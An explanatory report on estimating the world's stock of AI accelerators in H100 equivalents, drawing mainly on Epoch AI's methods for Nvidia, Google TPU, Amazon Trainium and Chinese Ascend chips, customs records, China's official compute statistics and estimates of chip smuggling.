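The first company has twice the second's capacity for training, while the second has five times the first's capacity for agentic inference. An average of the two weights would not describe capacity for either use. Separate figures also matter for growth rates when the mix of chips is changing quickly. One weight is enough for comparing fleets of the same chip in similar groups, since the ratio of their capacities is the same for either use.

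The two totals cannot be added, because a chip doing one job is unavailable for the other. If the second company spends half its chips' time on training, it has the equivalent of 25,000 H100s for training and 250,000 for inference. Reinforcement learning mixes the two kinds of work, so its chip time must also be divided between them. The training figure is still based on peak rates, and a forecaster who knows the utilisation of each type of chip should adjust for it.

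## Counting Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips

### Dies, packages and product names

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October, excluding sales to China. Epoch AI points out that Huang was counting dies. Each Blackwell package holds two, so 6 million dies is 3 million packages. Huang's figure of 4 million for the older Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) is the same in dies or packages, because each Hopper package has one processor die.

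The difference matters when converting the number into H100-equivalents (H100e), because published rates are for the whole package. A Blackwell package has about 2.5 times the H100's dense 8-bit rate, so 3 million packages equal about 7.5 million H100e. Mistaking the 6 million for packages would give 15 million.

Nvidia has named some racks by their number of packages and others by their number of dies. The GB200 NVL72 holds 72 packages with two processor dies each, or 144 dies in total. In March 2025 Nvidia announced its next-generation rack, which also holds 72 two-die packages, as the Vera Rubin NVL144, but later renamed it NVL72. The NVL576 for Rubin Ultra, also announced in March 2025, was to hold 144 packages of four dies each. Multiplying the number of racks by the number in the name can therefore give a count that is wrong by a factor of two or four.

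Google's names have the same problem. Google Cloud rents out groups of TPUs under names such as v5p-8 and v6e-8. A v5p-8 has four chips, because the 8 is the number of cores and each v5p chip has two, while a v6e-8 has eight chips. The TPU v7 has two compute dies in one package, and software treats each die as a separate device, so a full installation of 9,216 chips appears to a program as 18,432 devices. Google's published rate of 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second is for the whole package.

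### Nvidia: revenue divided by price

Nvidia rarely publishes unit sales, so Epoch AI estimates them from the company's accounts. For each product and quarter:

packages sold = computing revenue × the product's share of that revenue ÷ average price.

Nvidia reports the revenue every quarter. It rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2023 to $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025, and totaled $111.0 billion over the next three quarters. Each product's share of the revenue comes mostly from executives' remarks to investors. Nvidia reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for the quarter to January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that a GB200 package costs $33,000–42,000. If all that revenue came from GB200 computing hardware, Nvidia shipped between 260,000 and 330,000 packages.

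Prices are hard to estimate because Nvidia sells some GPUs inside complete servers. By one estimate, an eight-GPU H100 server cost 38% more than its GPUs alone, so dividing server revenue by the price of a bare GPU would overcount the chips. The error in the total is probably much smaller than 38%, since companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most servers and Nvidia reports networking revenue separately. Epoch AI uses wide price ranges to allow for this error.

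The table compares the model with Huang's figures, counting each Blackwell package as 2.5 H100e.

| Through October 2025 | Epoch AI's model | Nvidia | Model relative to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper packages (H100, H200) | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell packages | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Both, in H100e | 10.7 million | 11.5 million | −7% |

The close match for Hopper is weak evidence for the model, because Epoch AI had used Huang's figures to adjust its prices. Epoch AI's changelog describes a programming error that had made some prices too high. Correcting it pushed estimated Hopper sales above the figure Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, and the total hardly changed.

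Huang's numbers are also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. According to Huang, the 4 million Hopper GPUs brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI reads the accounts as showing about $126 billion, which would be about 5 million GPUs at that price. Rounding may explain part of the gap.

The 2.54 million Blackwell packages contain about 5 million dies, but Huang said 6 million, and that gap is too large to be explained by rounding. If both Huang's count and the estimated Blackwell revenue are right, the average price was about 15% lower than Epoch AI assumes. Nvidia may have sold more of the cheaper Blackwell versions than the model assumes, or Epoch AI may have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper.

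### Google: Broadcom's revenue and production costs

For years Google used its TPUs itself or rented them out, so the number of chips couldn't be estimated from sales to outside buyers. But Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, which does the physical design and orders the chips from TSMC. Epoch AI therefore starts its estimate with Broadcom's revenue.

For Broadcom's 2024 fiscal year, the calculation runs as follows:

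- Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI semiconductors, including networking chips.
- It told investors that custom accelerators made up roughly 65–70% of this, or $8–8.5 billion.
- Meta, the other main customer, spent about $1 billion with Broadcom.
- That leaves $7–7.5 billion for Google's TPUs.

Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue was about $20 billion in 2025. Custom accelerators made up about 65% of that, or $13 billion. Google probably accounted for about 90% of the $13 billion, or roughly $12 billion.

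Google and Broadcom do not publish the price of a TPU. Epoch AI adds up the estimated costs of the processor die, the high-bandwidth memory, the packaging, and the board, power parts and testing. It then allows for Broadcom's profit:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin).

A TPU v7 costs about $5,000 to make, so Google would pay $12,500 at a 60% margin. Epoch AI considers margins of 50% to 65% plausible, which would put the price between $10,000 and $14,300. Its median price estimate is $12,000. One research firm estimated $8,000, and at that price the same spending would buy 50% more chips than at $12,000.

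The mix of TPU versions has an even larger effect. The table shows what $12 billion would have bought if Google had spent it all on one version, based on Epoch AI's median prices and Google's published 8-bit rates.

| Version | Price | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5p | $6,000 | 2.0 million | 0.9 million |
| TPU v6e | $4,100 | 2.9 million | 2.7 million |
| TPU v7 | $12,000 | 1.0 million | 2.3 million |

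Google doesn't disclose the mix of TPU versions, so Epoch AI infers it from launch dates, industry reports and conversations with experts. In January 2026, Epoch AI concluded that Google had switched to newer versions faster than it had assumed, and it also lowered its estimates of Broadcom's margins. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% and their estimated computing power by 36%.

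Broadcom's revenue is becoming a less reliable guide to the number of Google's TPUs. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has begun shipping chips for OpenAI too, so Google's share of the revenue is changing. Google has also taken on MediaTek as a second supplier, and a count based only on Broadcom would miss the TPUs MediaTek supplies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*, MediaTek initially booked enough of TSMC's packaging capacity for 20,000 wafers, which could grow to 150,000 by 2027.

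### Amazon: a disclosure and two data centres

Epoch AI has the least confidence in its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips. In January 2026 it estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2s. Much of the evidence came from two data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic, in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Madison, Mississippi.

Satellite images can show a data centre's cooling equipment and, if they are sharp enough, the number of fans on each unit. Analysts can use this to estimate how much power the site can handle and therefore how many chips it could run. Epoch AI notes that images may not reveal who owns or uses the chips.

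From satellite images and Amazon's statements, Epoch AI estimated that the two sites had about 1.03 million Trainium2s at the end of 2025. Getting from there to a total requires two more assumptions:

total = chips at the two sites ÷ the sites' share of Anthropic's Trainium2s ÷ Anthropic's share of all Trainium2s.

Epoch AI assumed 70–85% for the first share and 60–90% for the second. Those ranges alone give a total of 1.35–2.5 million. When the model also allows for uncertainty about the sites, it gives 1.3–2.7 million, with a central estimate of 1.9 million.

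On 5 February 2026, Amazon reported "1.4 million chips landed", and Epoch AI adopted that figure in March. If the figure is right, the two sites held about 74% of all Trainium2s, close to the maximum of 77% under the assumed shares. The estimate for the sites may therefore have been sound and the estimate for chips elsewhere too high. Since a Trainium2 has about two-thirds of the H100's 8-bit rate, the correction removed roughly 0.7 million H100e from the count.

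"Landed" could mean delivered or already running. The number of older Amazon chips is much less certain, with estimates for 2024 ranging from 200,000 to 1 million. But each has about 30% of a Trainium2's performance, so even a million would add only about a fifth to the Trainium2 total. Epoch AI had not yet modelled the newer Trainium3 when it made the correction.

### Shipped, installed, owned and used

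Epoch AI's sales count is meant to cover delivered chips, but the TPU estimates cover chips that Broadcom has produced, and Amazon's figure may cover chips in use. Companies may have to wait for a building, power or networking equipment before they can install delivered chips, so a count of installed chips will be lower than a count of shipments. The gap grows when shipments rise faster than companies can build data centres.

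Ownership requires a separate estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Google's holdings at around 5 million H100e, about a quarter of the world total. TPUs accounted for almost 4 million of those H100e. The five largest American cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned more than 70% of the world total.

For these estimates, Epoch AI attributed every TPU to Google and every Trainium chip to Amazon, but planned to revisit the rule once Broadcom sold TPUs to other companies. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic committed to more than a million TPU v7s, buying about 400,000 and renting about 600,000 from Google. The purchased chips amount to about 930,000 H100 equivalents. Counting them as Google's would overstate Google's holdings but not change the world total.

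Many leading AI developers own few of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Epoch AI therefore keeps one dataset of the computing power that chip owners hold and another of the computing power that five developers use. A Trainium2 chip that Amazon owns and Anthropic rents appears in both, so adding an owner's total to a user's total can count it twice.

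Leaving retired chips in the sales totals, as Epoch AI does, causes little error while rapid growth keeps old chips a small share of the stock. If the computing power sold grows by a constant factor each year, then

share of all computing power ever sold that is more than *n* years old = 1 ÷ (annual growth factor)<sup>n</sup>.

When total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, chips more than four years old account for 2.6% of it, so the total would barely change if companies had scrapped them all. At 1.3-fold annual growth, they would account for 35%. Retirements also matter more in a count of units, because older chips are less powerful and so make up a larger share of units than of computing power.

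### World totals and growth

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported Epoch AI's first total on 8 January. Epoch AI later put cumulative sales at about 20 million H100e, more than half of it sold in 2025. New sales probably account for most of the difference, since the January estimate used Nvidia revenue only through October. Changes in method partly offset each other, as the TPU revision added about 1 million H100e, judging by the end-2025 TPU total, and the Trainium correction removed about 0.7 million.

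These totals leave out chips from Meta, Microsoft, Intel, Cerebras, Groq and smaller designers. Epoch AI thinks the omitted chips account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. Meta has deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips, but most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's performance.

The 15 million H100e of autumn 2025 would have grown to about 40 million by autumn 2026 at the 2.6-fold annual rate that Epoch AI reported on 18 November 2026. This extrapolation is rough because the two estimates may not cover the same months.

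Epoch AI has published two different doubling times for AI computing capacity.

| | Period | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* | Since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Juniewicz and You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* | Since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |

The earlier estimate was circulating by January 2026, and the later one appeared on 29 October. Both are estimates of growth in the computing power sold each quarter, measured in H100e. They differ mainly in that the later one excludes 2023, when growth was roughly 6-fold according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

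A simple example shows how one set of sales can produce both results. If sales grow 6-fold in one year and 2.5-fold in each of the next two, the average over the three years is

(6 × 2.5 × 2.5)<sup>1/3</sup> ≈ 3.3-fold a year.

The change in doubling time from seven to nine months therefore reflects a slowdown after 2023 that was already in the earlier data, not a slowdown during 2026, although new quarters and revised estimates also affect the later figure. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold a year for the earlier growth rate, and the later rate of 2.5-fold is only just below it.

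Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. It notes that Nvidia had not recorded any revenue from its new Rubin chips by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026.

Growth rates also depend on whether the forecaster counts units or computing power. Somala and You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimate that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026. Readers can calculate the previous quarter's figures from their growth rates.

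| Broadcom's fiscal quarter | TPUs shipped | H100e | H100e per TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, 2026 | 485,000 | 1 million | 2.1 |
| Third, 2026 | 800,000 | 2 million | 2.5 |
| Growth | 65% | 100% | 21% |

A TPU v7 counts as 2.3 H100e, so an average of 2.5 suggests that the third quarter included some more powerful chips. This fits CRN's report that Broadcom began shipping the next-generation TPU 8i then.

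Broadcom's third fiscal quarter ended on 2 August, so most of it fell in the second calendar quarter. Epoch AI converts fiscal quarters to calendar quarters by assuming that sales were steady within each fiscal quarter. When sales are rising quickly, this dates some chips too early. The effect on annual totals is small, but it can make a sudden jump like this one look more gradual.

### Counting from customs records

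Sales models estimate how many chips exist but reveal little about where they are. Customs records show which country goods entered and what they were worth. Most countries classify goods with the same six-digit codes, and AI hardware usually falls under one of three.

| Code | Official category | AI hardware | Other goods in the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Loose packages | Phone, car and PC processors |
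| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories for computers | GPU boards | Ordinary circuit boards and other computer parts |
| 8471.50 | Computer processing units | Servers | Ordinary servers and some desktop computers |

None of these codes separates accelerators from other goods. World Trade Atlas warns against treating trade totals based on them as counts of AI chips. Such totals can be broad. The Federal Reserve's (2026) monthly series of "AI-related" imports starts at about $24 billion for January 2022, more than twice what Nvidia earned from computing products in the whole of the following fiscal year.

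A chip can also change category on its way to the user. A factory in Taiwan may export it as a processor to Mexico, where another company builds it into a server and exports it to the United States as a computer. Adding up both countries' exports would count the chip's value twice. Records of chip imports alone have the opposite problem, because they miss chips inside finished products, as Miller (2025) points out in *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* Miller estimates that each year the United States imports about $40 billion of chips directly and about $50 billion more, net of exports, inside other goods.

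Packaging and re-exports also make it harder to count chips from trade data. Many chips that the United States records as imports were made in American factories and sent abroad for packaging. UN statistics treat Hong Kong as separate from mainland China, so a chip that passes through Hong Kong can count as an export twice. Since January 2026, chips sold to China under the new American licensing policy have had to go through the United States for testing. An analyst who counted gross imports would assign these chips to the wrong country.

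Even with the right goods and destination, customs records mainly give a value, which the analyst has to convert into chips. According to Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, the United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026. If all of it had been GB300 racks at $3–4 million each, the imports would have contained:

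- 36,000 to 48,000 racks
- 2.6 to 3.4 million GPU packages
- 6.4 to 8.6 million H100e

Any ordinary servers in the total would lower these figures. TPUs would raise them, because they provide much more computing power per dollar. At Epoch AI's prices, a TPU v7 costs about $5,000 per H100e, compared with about $17,000 for a GB300, excluding other server parts. An estimate from customs records therefore needs assumptions about prices and product mix similar to those in the sales models, and an error in those assumptions could affect both kinds of estimate.

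Exporting and importing countries sometimes record very different amounts for the same trade. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The choice of records can therefore change a country's estimated share.

Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, released on 27 October 2026, combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production, because customs records don't include chips that China makes and uses at home. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the resulting shares of computing power since 2022 as 72% for the United States and about 10% for China, including Chinese-made chips. That leaves about 18% for all other countries.

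These are shares by location, which can differ from shares by ownership. An American company's data centre in Malaysia counts towards Malaysia by location and towards the United States by ownership. The American share by location is close to the 70% or more that the five large American companies own, but largely by coincidence, because those companies have data centres abroad and other companies own chips in the United States.

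The difference is clearer for China. Epoch AI estimates that China's share by ownership was just over 5% at the end of 2025, about half its share by location. Domestic production does not explain the gap, because the ownership figure includes Huawei's chips. But the ownership figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate for these is 660,000 H100e, about 3% of the 20 million sold worldwide by then, and including them would bring China's share to between 8% and 9%.

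## Chinese accelerators and the computing power held in China

Chinese chips are harder to count than American ones because their makers publish few specifications and Huawei does not disclose how many it ships. The foreign hardware in China is also hard to count because smugglers brought in much of it.

### Specifications of the main chips

Huawei's Ascend chips provide most of the computing power that Chinese companies produce. The 910B has one large processor die, while the 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, has two dies of about 665 mm² each in one package. The 950, its flagship for 2026, has two smaller dies of about 400 mm² each. The 950PR version has slower memory and suits processing prompts, while the 950DT has faster memory and suits generating answers. Cambricon's main product is the Siyuan 590.

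The table uses specifications that Epoch AI compiled, in trillions of operations per second. The last two columns follow from them.

| Chip | 16-bit rate | 8-bit rate | TPP | A100e by TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 320 | 640 | 5,120 | 1.0 |
| Ascend 910C | 800 | 1,600 (assumed) | 12,800 | 2.6 |
| Ascend 950PR and 950DT | – | 1,000 | 8,000 | 1.6 |
| Siyuan 590 | 345 | 512 | 4,096 to 5,520 | 0.8 to 1.1 |

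Versions of the 910B perform between 280 and 400 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so one chip could count as 0.9 to 1.3 A100e. Huawei has not published an 8-bit rate for the 910C, and Epoch AI assumes it is twice the 16-bit rate.

The 950 is newer than the 910C but has less than two-thirds of its TPP. However, the 950 supports 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which the 910C does not. A developer who needs that format would have to run the 910C at its 16-bit rate, so the 950 would be 25% faster.

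Sources disagree about the TPP of the Siyuan 590. Its reported 8-bit rate implies 4,096, the brokerage Bernstein estimates 4,493, and a slide attributed to Cambricon's co-founder implies 5,520. Only the last figure is above the American limit of 4,800.

### Makers missing from published counts

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* covers many more accelerator makers than Epoch AI's sales count. The table counts each of ChinaTalk's H100-equivalents, which are based on 8-bit rates, as 3.17 A100e.

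| Maker | Chips sold | A100e per chip | Total A100e | In Epoch AI's count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei (910B) | 600,000 | 1.1 | 640,000 | Yes |
| Huawei (910C) | 650,000 | 2.4 | 1,582,000 | Yes |
| Alibaba's T-Head (PPU) | 470,000 | 0.5 | 224,000 | No |
| Baidu's Kunlunxin | 200,000 | 0.4 | 82,000 | No |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 0.8 | 140,000 | Yes |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 0.5 | 84,000 | No |
| Enflame, Iluvatar, Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren | 195,000 | 0.6 | 116,000 | No |
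| **Total** | **2,445,000** | **1.2** | **2,868,000** | |

The makers that Epoch AI leaves out accounted for about 42% of these chips but only 18% of the computing power. The values per chip are averages over each maker's sales, so they can't replace a datasheet for a particular model. ChinaTalk also omits Tsingmicro and Sunrise, which have each shipped at least 10,000 chips, because it found no specifications for them.

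Counts of "cards" can be broader still. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025 年）* (2025) from CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, cites a market of more than 2.7 million accelerator cards in 2024, over 820,000 of them Chinese. Epoch AI's estimates for that year total about 475,000 Ascends and Siyuan 590s. Other makers' chips account for part of the gap, and the 820,000 figure probably also includes weaker cards.

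Company accounts can mislead in the same way. Cambricon's annual report implies that it sold about 39,000 chips in 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that about 14,000 of these were small chips for edge devices, which brought in roughly 470 yuan ($65) each.

### How many Ascends Huawei made in 2025

A US Commerce Department official put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 Ascends, about a quarter of what most analysts estimate. Published figures differ partly because each 910C has two dies. The table counts one die for each 910B and two for each 910C, and uses the TPP values above.

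| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | Packages | Dies | Million A100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | – | – | 200,000 | 200,000 to 400,000 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 1,050,000 | 1.3 |
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 1,458,000 | 1.8 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 1,400,000 | 1.7 |

Bernstein's total is 13% lower than SemiAnalysis's when measured in packages but 31% lower when measured in computing power, because Bernstein expected fewer 910Cs. Epoch AI relied mainly on SemiAnalysis's estimate, which was the most detailed.

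Counts can also be confusing because Huawei had dies that it could not turn into finished chips. SemiAnalysis's estimate comes from *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), which projects that Huawei would have enough dies for roughly 1.2 million to 1.5 million Ascends in 2025 but would finish only 805,000 because it lacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

Even confusing dies with packages could not explain a fourfold gap. Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips from a wholly Chinese supply chain. This is plausible for processor dies, since Huawei had a large stock from Taiwan. But if the count also required Chinese memory, 200,000 would probably be too high, because China made very little HBM in 2025. Patel and colleagues reject the figure as "significantly off the mark", arguing that SMIC, China's leading foundry, could make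 over a million Ascend dies a year with a small share of its advanced capacity.

### Taiwanese dies, yields and memory

Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC in violation of export controls, according to Patel and colleagues. The Ascend accelerators they count for 2024 and 2025 contain about 2 million dies. The TSMC dies could have supplied all of these accelerators even if Huawei had lost 30% of the dies in packaging and testing, but Huawei also used dies from SMIC.

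As that stock runs out, Huawei depends more on SMIC, where large dies are more likely to have defects. If defects fall at random, then

share of dies without a defect = e<sup>−defects per mm² × die area</sup>.

In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of 137 mm² phone-processor dies work. At the same defect rate, 18% of 665 mm² dies would be defect-free, compared with 35% of 400 mm² dies. A wafer also holds more of the smaller dies, so it would yield about 3.3 times as many good ones. This probably explains why Huawei made the 950's dies smaller. Actual yields may be higher, since a maker can often disable a faulty part of a die and sell the rest.

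Memory has limited output more than processor dies have. Chinese companies acquired about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, including 7 million that Samsung shipped in the month between the announcement and enforcement of the December 2024 export controls. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so Patel and colleagues calculate that this supply was enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

Epoch AI's estimate of what remained for 2026 allows for other buyers and for losses in packaging:

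- Huawei received 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million.
- It had already used about 7.6 million to make 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, with 20% lost in packaging.
- The remaining 2.8 million were enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after the same losses.

Epoch AI then adds 150,000 910Cs, because HBM smuggled in during 2025 let Huawei save part of the stockpile.

### The 2026 estimate

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Ascend output to fall in 2026 because Chinese HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. A year later, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026.

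| Chip | Memory | Packages | Million A100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 1.2 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM from earlier years | 430,000 | 1.1 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.4 |
| 950DT | Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.1 |
| **Total** | | **1,500,000** | **2.8** |

The two forecasts give similar estimates of how many chips Chinese HBM could support. Most of the difference between the forecasts comes from the 950PR, which is not limited by the shortage because it uses slower memory. Patel and colleagues had considered such memory unsuitable for leading language models.

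Huawei's sales forecast raises some doubt about Epoch AI's estimate that it will make 1.5 million chips in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026), Huawei expected $12 billion of AI chip revenue for the year, which would be only $8,000 per chip if it sold all 1.5 million. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT. At that price, the 320,000 950DTs would bring in $6.4 billion, leaving less than $5,000 for each of the other chips. Either the other chips are cheap, Huawei's forecast was too low, or Huawei will sell fewer chips in 2026 than Epoch AI expects it to make.

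### Performance in training and inference

The 910C's specified 16-bit rate is 81% of the H100's, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed at about 60% of the H100's level, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. At that level, a 910C would be worth 1.9 A100e instead of 2.6, though one company's test is weak evidence for weighting every Ascend this way.

The evidence that Chinese chips can handle large training runs is mixed. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia chips. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. If it is true, large training runs on Chinese chips are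 possible, but it doesn't show how much time or hardware Meituan lost to faults.

Software is a large part of the problem with Chinese chips. Epoch AI describes their software as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them.

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks and has a combined TPP of 4.9 million, compared with 4.3 million for Nvidia's single-rack GB300 NVL72. Each 910C can send data at about 400 GB/s, less than half the rate of each GPU in the Nvidia rack. Huawei's planned system of 8,192 chips has faster links, but its chips share parts of the network, which may delay communication between distant chips.

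Ascend chips have a clearer role in running models. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia for inference and has no current plans to train on them. That many chips would equal about 256,000 A100e by TPP and make up half of the 950DTs in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate.

### Huawei's Horinger site

Huawei already runs a data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, with about the same rated computing power as DeepSeek's planned cluster. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates the site's capacity at 81,000 H100e, or 257,000 A100e. That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

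Epoch AI estimated power from satellite images of the cooling equipment, as it did for Amazon's data centres. It also looked for signs that each building was in use, such as water vapour, parked cars and coloured blurs on the fans, which suggest they are turning. It converted the power into computing capacity using the efficiency of the chips Huawei probably had at the time.

| Date | Building that opened | Total power for computing (MW) | Total H100e | Total A100e |
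|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 42 | 19,000 | 60,000 |
| May 2026 | 4 | 87 | 41,000 | 130,000 |
| August 2026 | 5 | 170 | 81,000 | 257,000 |
| December 2026 (projected) | 2 | 216 | 104,000 | 330,000 |
| February 2028 (projected) | 6 | 351 | 141,000 | 447,000 |

The images do not show which chips are inside. Epoch AI assumes a mixture of 910Bs and 910Cs. At those chips' 8-bit rates, 81,000 H100e is equivalent to about 100,000 910Cs or about 250,000 910Bs. The projection for Building 6 starts from reports that it can hold 100,000 Ascend 950s and assumes about 76% of the racks will be occupied.

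Local statistics are only a loose check on Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's site. 廉 (2026) reports that Hohhot, the city that includes Horinger, had more than 125,000 petaflops of computing power by the end of 2025, 96% of it for AI. If this is a 16-bit figure, the AI part equals about 385,000 A100e, roughly six times the estimate for the site at that time. The two figures are compatible because other companies also have data centres in the city.

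### China's exaflop statistic

The Chinese government publishes a national total for "intelligent computing power" (智能算力) in exaflops (EFLOPS). One exaflop is a million trillion operations per second, or 1,000 petaflops. The white paper *2023 智能算力发展白皮书* (2023) defines the term as the capacity of computer systems to train and run AI models, usually on GPUs, neural processors, programmable chips and single-purpose chips. The total therefore includes both foreign and Chinese hardware.

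CAICT's *中国算力发展指数白皮书* (2021) excluded personal computers, other terminals and edge devices from its count of China's computing power, and a translated edition also left out Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. The series converted AI computing power to 32-bit operations, whereas recent figures use 16-bit operations, so a graph joining the two would show a false jump.

The table converts recent values at the A100's dense 16-bit rate.

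| End of | Published by | EFLOPS | Million A100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | CAICT | 788 | 2.5 |
| December 2025 | National Data Administration | 1,590 | 5.1 |
| June 2026 | Industry ministry | 2,185 | 7.0 |
| June 2026 | State data research institute | 2,400 | 7.7 |
| July 2026 | National Data Administration | 2,450 | 7.9 |
| September 2026 | Industry ministry | 2,592 | 8.3 |

Xinhua's *工信部：9月底我国智能算力规模同比增长146%* (2026) gives the latest figure but does not state the bit width. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that the ministry's June 2026 value was up 177% from a year earlier. This implies 789 EFLOPS for June 2025, almost exactly CAICT's 16-bit figure, so the ministry's series almost certainly uses 16 bits too.

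The statistic is a peak figure, and it isn't labeled as dense or sparse. If operators reported sparse rates for all their chips, the true total would be half as large, or 4.2 million A100e.

Official figures from different bodies for June 2026 differ by 10%. The National Data Administration reported 2,450 EFLOPS for July, but its platform monitored only 1,450 of them, according to *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (高 and 向, 2026). The figure for the rest presumably depends on other reporting.

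New chips are unlikely to account for all the recorded growth. The total rose by 802 EFLOPS in the second half of 2025, equal to 2.6 million A100e, but Huawei's output for the whole year was about 1.7 million and legal sales of the H20 had stopped. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a forecast from the research firm IDC of 1,037 EFLOPS for the end of the year, far below the 1,590 that officials later reported. Operators may have switched on chips they already had, or officials may have begun counting more sites. The June and December figures also come from different bodies.

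The ministry's target for 2030 is 9,800 EFLOPS, or 31 million A100e. Reaching it would require growth of about 37% a year from September 2026, compared with the 146% recorded over the previous year.

### How Chinese policy separates domestic and foreign chips

Chinese policy generally favours domestic hardware but sets no performance threshold like the American one. The national plan for computing infrastructure encourages operators to use "secure and trustworthy" hardware and software. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had told data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign ones.

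A rule about domestic chips depends on what makes a chip domestic. Published counts usually classify a chip by its designer, so a 910C counts as Chinese even if TSMC made its dies and Samsung made its memory. A rule based on where the parts were made would exclude that chip but might include a 910C with SMIC dies and Chinese memory. The two chips would have the same TPP, and a buyer might not be able to tell them apart.

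### Estimates of smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two methods to reach its median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e (2.1 million A100e) through the end of 2025.

The first follows chips as they leave legal supply chains. Indictments and news reports describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, equal to 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up almost 90% of this total. In one, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. The other is based on reports of chips missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Most of the allegations have not been proven in court.

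Epoch AI reduces the total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may not have reached China, then increases it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators and journalists detect a median of 25% of the trade, with a range of 10% to 80%. This assumption affects the estimate more than any other, since halving the detection rate doubles the result. The median estimate is 530,000 H100e.

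The second method estimates sales inside China:

chips smuggled = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share that passes through sellers.

For 2024, Epoch AI's ranges are 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. The geometric midpoints, about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips per seller, give a total of roughly 144,000 smuggled chips if 82% of them pass through such sellers. Repeating the calculation with Epoch AI's full ranges for both years and converting to H100e gives a median of 700,000.

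The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, developed the seller-based method for an earlier estimate covering only 2024. The table compares that estimate with Epoch AI's figures, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | CNAS, 2024 | Epoch AI, 2024 | Epoch AI, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |
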